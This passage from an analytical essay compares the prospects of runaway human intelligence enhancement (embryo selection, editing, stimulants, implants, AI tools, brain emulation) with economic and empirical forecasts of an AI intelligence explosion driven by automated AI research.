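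In principle, the gains could accumulate over generations, because children inherit the favourable variants. But some of the results that Gusev reviews suggest caution. In one analysis of the UK Biobank, variants' direct effects on a person's own IQ were negatively correlated (−0.59) with the effects linked to the same variants in that person's parents. If both effects were real, some of the gain might disappear in the next generation. Gusev thinks it more likely that the studies contain a source of error that nobody yet understands, which would also be a reason not to rely heavily on the scores over several rounds of selection.

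No one born after this kind of selection has reached adulthood yet. Branwen dates the first such birth to mid-2020, so that child will turn 20 in 2040. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling, not clinical outcomes. Another review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, reports warnings from professional societies that it isn't ready for clinics.

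### Editing many variants at once

Embryo selection can use only the variants that the parents carry. Even if a genetic score captured every genetic effect, and genes accounted for 80% of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by less than 15 points. Editing has no such limit, but each variant linked to intelligence has a tiny effect, so geneticists would have to edit a great many of them.

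They would also need to know which variants affect intelligence, which a polygenic score alone cannot establish. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a harmless variant is often inherited with a nearby one that affects the brain. A score can use the harmless variant as a marker, but editing it would achieve nothing. Suppose that each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point. A gain of 15 points would take 75 edits, or 150 if geneticists picked the wrong variant half the time. Every edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere. Branwen's survey of the technology in 2016 and 2017 found that it could make only a few different edits at a time.

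Peter Visscher and colleagues, including Savulescu, published a theoretical analysis of heritable polygenic editing in *Nature* in 2025. They calculated that changing fairly few variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of illnesses such as coronary artery disease, though they accepted that the method was still speculative. Carmi, the legal scholar Henry Greely and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell replied in the same journal that editing embryos against disease was unsafe and unproven. Even if the calculations are right, they are hard to extend to intelligence. Some diseases have common variants with fairly large effects, which would be the obvious ones to edit first, but geneticists have found nothing comparable for IQ.

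Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly also expects selection to be the main practical method for now. He told SynBioBeta that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away" (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*). His company sells selection, so he has an interest in saying so, but Carmi and his co-authors don't, and they are at least as doubtful about editing.

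### Eggs and sperm from other cells

A different technology would produce eggs and sperm from stem cells, which researchers might make from a person's skin. Scientists have done this in mice. If it worked in people, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five. As the table shows, going from five embryos to 100 would only about double the expected gain with Herasight's score, from 5.5 points to 11.9.

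Repeating embryo selection over several generations would have a much larger effect than doing it once. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn donors' cells into eggs and sperm, create embryos and pick those with the highest scores. They would take stem cells from these embryos rather than implant them, turn the cells into new eggs and sperm, and start again. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. Branwen suggests that about a dozen generations might raise a trait by many standard deviations, perhaps within a year. If each generation added 5 IQ points, twelve would add 60.

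This would almost eliminate the time that selection over many generations now requires, but the child would still take 25 years to become a researcher. A century would therefore allow four rounds, though each might achieve as much as a dozen ordinary generations of selection.

It would also make the wait for results a bigger problem. Geneticists test their scores on adults with ordinary combinations of genes. After a dozen generations in a dish, the embryos would have combinations far outside that range, and nobody would have checked along the way whether the scores still worked. Karavani and colleagues note that breeding for productivity has caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens. Breeders can see such problems within a few years, but in people they might not show up for decades, by which time clinics could have used the same method on many more children.

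Iterated selection may itself be decades away. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues wrote that making human eggs from stem cells was not close to clinical use. A median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, cited on the EA Forum, is that the first baby from such cells will be born in the 2030s. That birth would require one generation of laboratory-made eggs or sperm, while iterated selection would need the process to work reliably many times in a row.

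### How large could the gains become?

In *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, Schaefer argues that intelligence depends on thousands of genetic interactions and on the environment, so changing one gene at a time would make little difference to it. Changing many genes would affect other traits as well, and working out the combined consequences would take years of careful study. He thinks the most likely enhancements in our lifetime are single-gene changes with modest benefits that are fairly easy to measure.

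Genetic enhancement also involves trade-offs. The first children with edited genomes, twins born in China in 2018, received a change intended to protect them from HIV. Scientists have suspected that the protective variant makes people more susceptible to West Nile virus. Selection also involves trade-offs, since variants linked to higher IQ are linked to a higher risk of autism and anorexia, though to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. These trade-offs would reduce the value of genetic enhancement but not necessarily eliminate it.

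Schaefer also observes that geneticists have often promised too much. The sequencing of the human genome was supposed to revolutionise medicine, but the results have been mixed. This is a good reason to distrust optimistic timelines, but a weaker reason to expect small gains in the long run, since a technology can arrive late and still be powerful.

The futurist John Smart went further in *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), a reply to Kurzweil. He expected people to reach the natural limits of human ability in the coming decades, but saw nothing that would take them beyond those limits. He wrote that biology is "far too frail, slow, complex, and well defended", meaning that both molecules and social customs resist interference. He added that by the time anyone could substantially improve human biology, people would probably prefer the more powerful technology around them.

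Smart does not say where the natural limits are, which is the main point in dispute. The physicist Stephen Hsu, a founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, thinks they are extremely far away. Schaefer finds it discouraging that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, but Hsu's argument starts from the same fact. Everyone has a mix of better and worse variants, and nobody has close to all the better ones.

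A simple calculation shows why this could leave so much room. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and independently, and that a person has a 50% chance of getting the better version of each. The average person would have 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu reaches a similar figure, equivalent to an IQ of more than 1,000, although he admits that IQ scores may have no meaning in that range.

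The maximum depends heavily on how common the better versions already are. If each had a frequency of 90%, the maximum would be 33 standard deviations above average, and at 99% it would be 10. Natural selection tends to keep seriously harmful variants rare, so the lower figures may be more realistic for some of the variation. But even 10 standard deviations would be far beyond any known person.

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation adds up the effects of the variants. Geneticists have measured these effects in people with ordinary mixtures of variants, where addition works fairly well. They have no evidence that it would still work in someone with thousands more of the better variants than anyone has ever had. Variants that are harmless individually might be disastrous in combination, because a brain has to develop in the right order, use no more energy than the body can supply,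 and stay healthy for decades.

Hsu points out that farmers have bred some traits of plants and animals many standard deviations from where they began. This is good evidence that existing variation can carry a species well beyond its normal range. It is less clear that this holds for intelligence. A chicken with weak legs may still be profitable if it grows fast enough, but a person with an exceptional memory and a serious illness may never do any research.

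Schaefer and Hsu are mostly answering different questions. Schaefer asks what geneticists can do in the next few decades, and his pessimism fits the evidence from embryo selection, where even hopeful estimates of the practical gain are below 10 points. Hsu asks what human DNA would permit if geneticists could rearrange it freely. Both could be right. Gains could stay small for a long time, then become large if iterated selection or large-scale editing began to work.

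Gains far below Hsu's maximum would still matter. If geneticists achieved a twentieth of it, the average enhanced child would be 5 standard deviations above today's mean, a level that about one person in 3.5 million now reaches. A single cohort of 100,000 such children would outnumber everyone alive today at that level by about 40 to 1. Their work might well bring a technological singularity in the broad sense of a break with earlier history, but the world would have some 25 years to prepare while they grew up.

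## Drugs, brain implants and computer tools

Adults can use new drugs and computer tools immediately, so these enhancements avoid the 25-year wait for enhanced embryos to become researchers. But runaway progress also requires each enhancement to make people better at research and help them develop the next one. Stimulants have small and uneven effects on healthy people, and brain implants have so far restored lost abilities without extending normal ones. Computer tools improve quickly but don't change the people who use them much.

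### Enhancements that adults can replace

Some enhancements for adults are still hard to replace. Sparrow worries about scarring, drug dependence and devices that, like cochlear implants, work best if a young brain learns to use them. Surgeons may also have to remove tissue that a later device would need. He imagines people who have a USB port installed in the neck, which damages the nerves they would need for FireWire, a rival type of connection. Computer makers have since abandoned FireWire and kept USB, so the people who couldn't upgrade would have had the port that lasted. Anyone who chooses an implant for life has to guess which technology will survive, as well as how soon a better version will appear.

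Drugs are easier to replace than implants, but Sparrow points out that taking several drugs in succession, each for a long time, may carry risks that none of them carries alone. External devices avoid most of these problems, and he suggests that portable ones could do many of the jobs of implants, though less efficiently. If so, a device replaced every two years might soon outperform an implant kept for twenty. The implant would have a lasting advantage only for jobs that require direct contact with nerves.

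### Stimulants in healthy adults

The drugs that healthy people most often take to think better are methylphenidate (Ritalin), modafinil and d-amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. *Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey in which 14% of people said they had used such drugs for this purpose in the past year, up from 5% in 2015.

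*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared a single dose of a drug with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. It measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Drug | In medical use since | Overall effect | Abilities that improved |
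|---|---|---|---|
| d-amphetamine | 1930s | none found | none |
| Methylphenidate | 1950s | 0.21 | recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 1990s | 0.12 | updating of working memory (0.28) |

An effect size of 0.21 means that the average person on methylphenidate would do better than about 58% of people on a placebo. This may be an overestimate, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary figures, and they used the highest dose from each study that tested several.

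Other researchers have found similar results. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) combined 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants. The drugs improved inhibitory control and short-term memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and memory after a delay by 0.45, but had no significant effect on working memory. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), Repantis, Bovy and colleagues gave healthy men methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine. They found a few small effects on particular abilities, but none for modafinil.

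A better score on a laboratory test doesn't guarantee better work. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 healthy students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third had only placebos. The placebo group averaged 37.8 out of 72 points, compared with 39.4 for the group that took the drug before studying and 40.9 for the group that took it before the exam. The differences were not statistically significant.

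The title of that paper is too confident. The last group and the placebo group differed by 3.1 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect that Roberts and colleagues found. With only about 25 students in each group, chance could easily have produced a difference of that size or hidden a real effect. The paper's Bayesian analysis did favour no effect, but it compared no effect with alternatives that included large effects, so it is weaker evidence against a small effect.

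*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) gives more reason for doubt. It tested 40 adults on a harder task, the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Each participant tried the task on all three stimulants and on a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best solution, which was about half the time, and the solutions they submitted were slightly less valuable on average. People worked harder on the drugs, spending about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate, but each move achieved less because they searched less systematically.

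People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo also tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those below average tended to rise above it. If the same happened in research, stimulants would help weaker researchers and hold back the most productive ones, who may contribute a large share of the discoveries. The experiment can't establish that, because it tested only forty people on one kind of puzzle, but it does show that people can try harder without thinking better.

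Kappes and colleagues found that people on methylphenidate responded faster in a test of sustained attention, taking 338 milliseconds compared with 379 on a placebo. Their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because it was already near 90%.

That experiment mainly tested honesty, and Savulescu was one of the researchers. Participants rolled a die in private and earned money when they reported certain numbers, which honest people would report about half the time. Those on the placebo reported winning numbers 61% of the time, and those on methylphenidate 54%. This gives Savulescu a little evidence in his dispute with Sparrow about whether drugs can change moral behaviour, but it comes from one experiment with about 50 people in each group.

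### Are the drugs getting better?

Unlike consumer electronics, the drugs in the table show no trend of improvement over time. Modafinil, the newest of the three, has a smaller overall effect than methylphenidate, which is about 40 years older.

The next drugs may work differently. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's notice *FDA approves Orzeyful for narcolepsy type 1 in adults* (2026) describes the first approved drug to target the cause of narcolepsy type 1. Patients lack orexin, a chemical that helps keep people awake, and the drug stimulates one of the receptors that orexin normally acts on. In an early trial, it also kept healthy men more awake than a placebo did, according to NeurologyLive's *Takeda’s TAK-861 Shows Promise in Improving Wakefulness in Phase 1 Trial*.

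That trial did not show that healthy people could safely sleep less. If a later drug cut a night's sleep from eight hours to six, people would be awake for 18 hours a day instead of 16, a gain of 12.5%. A drug that eliminated sleep would increase waking time by 50%, which is the maximum possible. Such drugs might be very valuable, but they could not keep adding waking time indefinitely.

Orexin also shows how long a drug can take to develop. Scientists discovered it in 1998, 28 years before regulators approved the new drug, which is long enough for a child conceived that year to become a researcher. Several companies can work at once, so new drugs need not be 28 years apart. But even though adults can take a drug immediately, they have to wait for someone to develop a better one, and making chemists slightly more alert will hardly shorten that wait.

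### Brain implants and the speed of speech

Enthusiasts once expected implants to improve much faster than drugs. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) criticises a forecast that communication from the brain would be as fast as speech by 2020 if progress continued at the same rate as in previous years. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and four years later they could send 40, which Nordmann converts into five letters.

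Nordmann calls this mindless extrapolation, and the forecast does not follow from the two measurements. A word is about five letters, and people speak at about 150 words a minute. If the rate had kept growing 20-fold every four years, it would have matched speech by 2013 and reached some 36,000 words a minute by 2020. If it had risen by the same number of bits each year, it would have been only about four words a minute in 2020. To match speech in 2020, it had to double about every 23 months, which is close to Moore's law for computer chips, so the forecasters may have borrowed that pace.

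The forecast failed. In 2017 Pandarinath and colleagues reported that a paralysed person with an implant could type about 40 letters, or eight words, a minute. Progress then sped up. In 2023 two American teams used implants to decode what paralysed people were trying to say. Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute with a woman who had motor neurone disease, and Metzger and colleagues reached 78 with a woman who had had a stroke. Each system got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues achieved 97.5% accuracy with another patient, but at 32 words a minute.

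Going from one word a minute in 2006 to 78 in 2023 means doubling about every 32 months. This compares different methods and ignores errors, but it is much closer to the forecast than Nordmann's criticism would lead one to expect. Vinge had written in 1993 that even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke patients. At Nordmann's eight bits a letter, 78 words a minute is about 52 bits a second. (English is so predictable that a letter really carries much less information than that, so the figure is useful only for comparison.)

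Nordmann thought the critical limit was concentration, because sending bits from the brain was far more tedious than speaking. He argued that to overcome this limit, scientists would need to know much more about how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain. The engineers avoided this problem by detecting the signals with which the brain tries to move the lips, tongue and jaw. Software turns these signals into likely words, so nobody has to understand the thought behind them. Users still have to try to speak, which can be tiring. Only imagining the words might take less effort, and in 2025 Kunz and colleagues decoded imagined sentences with up to 74% accuracy.

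These implants restore a lost ability. For someone who cannot speak, 78 words a minute is a large improvement, but a healthy person can already speak about twice as fast without brain surgery. Even an implant faster than speech might do little for research. A scientist dictating at 150 words a minute could finish a 7,000-word paper in 47 minutes. The paper takes months because of the experiments and the thinking, which a faster connection to a computer would not shorten much.

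A faster route into the brain might be more useful, but people also have to make sense of what they receive. Nordmann notes, for example, that laboratory chips can take more and more measurements from a drop of blood, yet doctors already have more physiological information than they can put to good use.

Vinge considered a very fast connection through the optic nerve, which he thought could carry about a million bits a second. Surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes precisely and know in detail how vision works. Adding a new channel without giving up an existing one would be much harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming, and proposed starting with animal experiments. In people, such an implant would bring back the 25-year wait and would probably be impossible to replace, so the most powerful implants may be the hardest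 to update.

### Vinge's "much easier road"

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He argued that the hardest problems of development had already been solved in human beings, so people could build on human minds, whereas AI researchers would first have to work out what human beings are and then build machines that fully matched them. He also thought that amplification was already happening, mostly unnoticed, whenever people found better ways to get or share information. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

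Some of his proposals have been widely adopted. He wanted people to have access to computers and networks without sitting at a desk, and billions now carry smartphones. He also wanted people to use the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and thought this might bring about the singularity before anything else. The Internet has made information easier to find, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity kept falling as researchers adopted computers and the Internet. Productivity might have fallen faster without these tools, but they did not produce runaway progress.

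Vinge's reason for thinking that AI would be harder has not held up well. Engineers built systems with many human skills without first having to work out what human beings are. They trained large neural networks on text and images that people had produced, and the networks acquired skills that nobody had programmed into them. Vinge was right, however, that AI research would have applications in intelligence amplification, since many of the tools people now use to amplify their own thinking are AI systems.

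Chess shows how such a partnership can change as programs improve. Vinge proposed that tournaments should admit teams of people and computers, to find out how much better a team could play than a program alone. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, played such a match in 1998. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. For a time, skill at working with a program mattered a great deal. But because the programs kept improving while people did not, a human partner can now add very little to the strongest ones.

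### Trials of people working with AI

In most kinds of work, people still contribute more than they do in chess, and AI tools do not always help them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied 16 experienced software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each of 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

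This is a warning against relying on what people say about their own enhancement. It is less useful as a guide to what AI tools can do, because they have improved since early 2025. In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, developers returning from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, while new recruits needed about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part, or had held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI.

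The developers who took part in both trials may have become better at using AI, but they are unlikely to have become much more intelligent in a year. If they really went from losing time to saving it, most of the change probably came from improvements in the tools.

Other experiments compare people working with an AI system to the system alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI system and to worsen them when the AI system was better, perhaps because people overruled it at the wrong times.

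These experiments mostly involved short tasks, whereas research requires people to choose problems and judge which results matter. But they fit the pattern seen in chess, in which a tool helps its user most while the user still does something better than the tool.

### When the tool improves and the person does not

Human judgement limits how far better tools can speed up research. If it takes up two days of a ten-day project, tools that did everything else instantly would make the researcher only five times as fast. For the speed to rise without limit, the time spent on human judgement must shrink towards zero. Better tools could take over the judgement, but the person would then contribute almost nothing, and any runaway progress would come from machines rather than from human enhancement.

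External tools count as human enhancement here, but even if we treat a person and their tool as a single enhanced thinker, we can still ask what each contributes. If another competent person could get the same results with the tool, the first person's abilities don't explain the improvement. If the tool could work just as well alone, none of the improvement comes from the person. Implanting the tool in the brain would not change either conclusion.

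Runaway human enhancement would therefore require people themselves to keep improving, for example by learning from their tools how to design better ones. Students already learn from computers, and chess players train with programs that can beat them. But each generation has to start again from childhood, and people learn much more slowly than engineers can replace software, so people's share of the improvement would probably fall with each round.

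Even a limited increase in speed could matter a great deal. If every researcher worked five times as fast, a century of progress might take 20 years. That might count as a singularity in the loose sense of a break with earlier history, but it would not be an intelligence explosion among people.

### Whole brain emulation

People could escape this limit if they became software. In whole brain emulation, scientists would scan a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. If the method succeeded, the emulation would have the person's memories and skills. It might also be conscious, although philosophers disagree about that.

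The biological delay would then disappear, because a copy of a trained researcher could start work immediately. Engineers could also make thousands of copies. If an emulation ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, 25 years of experience would take about nine days. The argument that rules out a finite-time singularity for genetic enhancement would no longer apply. But as Chalmers observed, a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. The emulations would still have to discover how to improve their own minds, though they could test changes on copies and see the results much sooner than geneticists could.

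Nobody is close to doing this with a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone is also not enough. Scientists mapped a tiny worm's 302 neurons in 1986 but still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour on a computer, partly because the map does not show how strongly each neuron affects the others.

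Whole brain emulation is both the extreme case of human enhancement and a way to build an artificial mind. The first emulations would think much like the people they were copied from, so one could reasonably call them enhanced people. If they then rewrote themselves until little of the original brain's design remained, their runaway self-improvement would be hard to distinguish from that of AI systems.

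## What carries over to forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion

Some reasons for doubting runaway human enhancement depend on human biology and do not apply to AI. For example, engineers can copy or revise an AI system without waiting for a child to grow up. Other reasons, such as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, apply to research of any kind, including AI research.

| Reason to doubt a runaway | Human enhancement | AI |
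|---|---|---|
| Past trends may not continue | Applies | Applies |
| Improvements get harder to find | Applies | Applies, but returns may still be high enough |
| A round takes about 25 years | Applies to embryos and young children | Does not apply |
| Nobody can copy an enhanced researcher | Applies | Does not apply |
| Experiments need time and equipment | Applies | Applies, especially to computing power |
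| Tools improve but their users do not | Applies to external tools | Applies until AI does all the research |
| Intelligence differs from skill at creating intelligence | Applies | Weaker, since AI systems already do AI research |
| Few economists predict a singularity | Weak evidence | Out of date |

Sparrow's warning about extrapolation applies fully to AI, because much of the case for an AI intelligence explosion extrapolates from a few years of rapidly improving results. His examples of slow progress, such as antibiotics and fusion power, are less relevant to an explosion in software. But they suggest that very intelligent AI systems might take a long time to transform medicine or energy, since they would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish and power stations to be built.

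Chiang objects that a brilliant person might not know how to make anyone more intelligent. This objection is weaker against forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion, because AI research is mostly programming and running experiments, and AI systems already do a good deal of both.

The largest difference from human enhancement is that AI systems can be copied. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper's range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that systems as good as experts would cost no more to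 run than today's, and it leaves open whether 20 million researchers could get enough computing power for their experiments.

### Rounds of months instead of decades

A large training run, in which engineers build a new model from data, can take three months or more. If a full round of improvement took three months, 100 rounds would fit into the 25 years between an embryo's conception and the start of a research career. Suppose each round raised research ability by 10%. Genetic enhancement would then raise it by 46% in a century, while AI research would raise it about 45-fold in a decade. This assumes that the gains never shrink, which sceptics dispute.

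Rounds could also be much shorter or longer, depending on what the AI systems improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possibilities, from better chips to changes in the software around a model. Changes to that software might take hours, while a better training method has to wait for the next training run. New chips can take years, because companies have to manufacture them and build data centres. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

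The proof that ruled out a finite-time singularity for genetic enhancement also applies to AI, unless the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord warns against confusing the length of a round with the time ability takes to double. Suppose every round takes three months, and ability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and rises 16-fold in the third. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75. Even if the doubling time kept falling towards zero in this way, ability would be finite at every date.

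Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make the rounds arbitrarily short. He regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the default form of explosive growth when research proceeds in rounds. Such growth would be enough for an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. The absence of the 25-year delay therefore matters because AI could improve greatly within a few years, whether or not the mathematics includes a singularity.

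### What economists now estimate

In 2015, Sparrow could fairly write that few economists predicted a singularity. Several economists have since built detailed models of how AI might accelerate its own development, although modeling an explosion doesn't mean expecting one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns: progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

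Such results depend on how strong the feedback is. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which work that only people can do never holds back output. It says such bottlenecks are important, but finds that automation could overcome them if it spread to new tasks quickly enough. It also notes that if the feedback is barely strong enough for an explosion, the effect on output might take many decades to appear. The earlier growth model behaved the same way when *k* was slightly above 1.

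The most important number in the debate is *r*, the returns to research effort. In the terms of that growth model, *r* is *p* divided by *b*, where *p* is how strongly a larger or better research workforce raises output and *b* is how quickly further improvements get harder. If AI did all the research, progress would speed up if *r* were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of these estimates, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks. The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values at which progress would fade.

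The 17-month figure is less secure than *r* because it depends on the difference between *p* and *b*. The calculation uses 1.40 for *p* and 1.01 for *b*. A *p* of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would produce 2.6 times as much. Normally one would expect them to produce less than twice as much, because some would duplicate each other's work. If *p* and *b* were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

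The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the period they cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers, or from methods that work well only on large computers. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after the main training run, and including these would raise *r*.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

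These estimates of *r* describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the present feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must be greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, which they put at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year;
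- how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, which nobody has measured well;
- how much more capable the systems become when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5.

The last figure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The middle quantity must therefore be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

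The best available evidence suggests that each additional point raises productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

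Their conclusion is reasonable for the period as a whole, but an average can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, it would be 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

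The two papers' figures are hard to reconcile. The value of about 1 covers all research inputs, including computing power. Ho and Whitfill's estimates cover only researchers, so they should be lower, but they are higher. Neither set of estimates is reliable enough to settle whether full automation would lead to an explosion.

### Computing power and uneven progress

Computing power may limit the speed of AI progress as childhood limits the speed of human enhancement. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If automated researchers have to test new ideas on ever larger models, millions of them would soon be waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, because researchers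 can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from tests on small ones.

Better algorithms might also be useless without larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but any quality above the level of computing power has no effect. If computing power stays at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing.

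Progress could also stall if AI systems are good at only some parts of research. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computing power to zero, the other would still use 50 units, so training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect limited gains like this, which they call "growth spurts", especially in work whose results a computer can check quickly.

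AI systems might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. The link Chalmers required between the self-improving ability and the abilities people care about would then be weak. A system that excelled at optimising code might still do poorly at biology, where feedback from experiments is slow and expensive.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding doubts that much would change even if machines took over research completely. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that Intel's growth slowed even though its chips helped design their successors. Vinding expects that with a million times as many programmers, hardware and energy would become scarce instead, and progress would again depend on the whole economy.

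Intel is a good example of feedback without a runaway, but its engineers did not multiply whenever its chips improved. If AI systems replaced the engineers, better software would directly increase the number of engineers. Vinding's point about hardware and energy still holds, and it suggests a limit on how far a software explosion could go. However, his argument does not establish whether the explosion would reach that limit after a twofold improvement or a thousandfold one, and these outcomes would be very different.

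### AI systems doing AI research

The best-known measure of progress is METR's "time horizon". METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it, and an AI system's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the results in *Import AI 455* (2026).

| Year | AI system | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
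| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

This is a 1,440-fold rise, or one doubling about every four and a half months. Chan and colleagues write that the doubling time was about seven months at first and has been about three months since 2024. They extend the recent trend to predict that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and call this extrapolation tentative.

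Any forecast of the length of tasks AI can complete should be tentative, because the same series of tests has produced three different doubling times. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, a doubling time of seven months leads to tasks of about five weeks of work by mid-2028. A doubling time of four and a half months leads to about five months of work, and one of three months leads to nearly four years.

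The horizon is also a limited measure. A researcher who failed half the time would need close supervision, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Its tests may therefore be least informative when AI systems begin to take on long research projects.

AI companies have more direct evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this work, so the second figure warrants some caution. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* adds that, according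 to OpenAI, AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

Anthropic has nonetheless found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, making progress only about 1.35 times as fast. People can also become the bottleneck in new places. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as AI produced more of Anthropic's code, the people who review it could not keep up.

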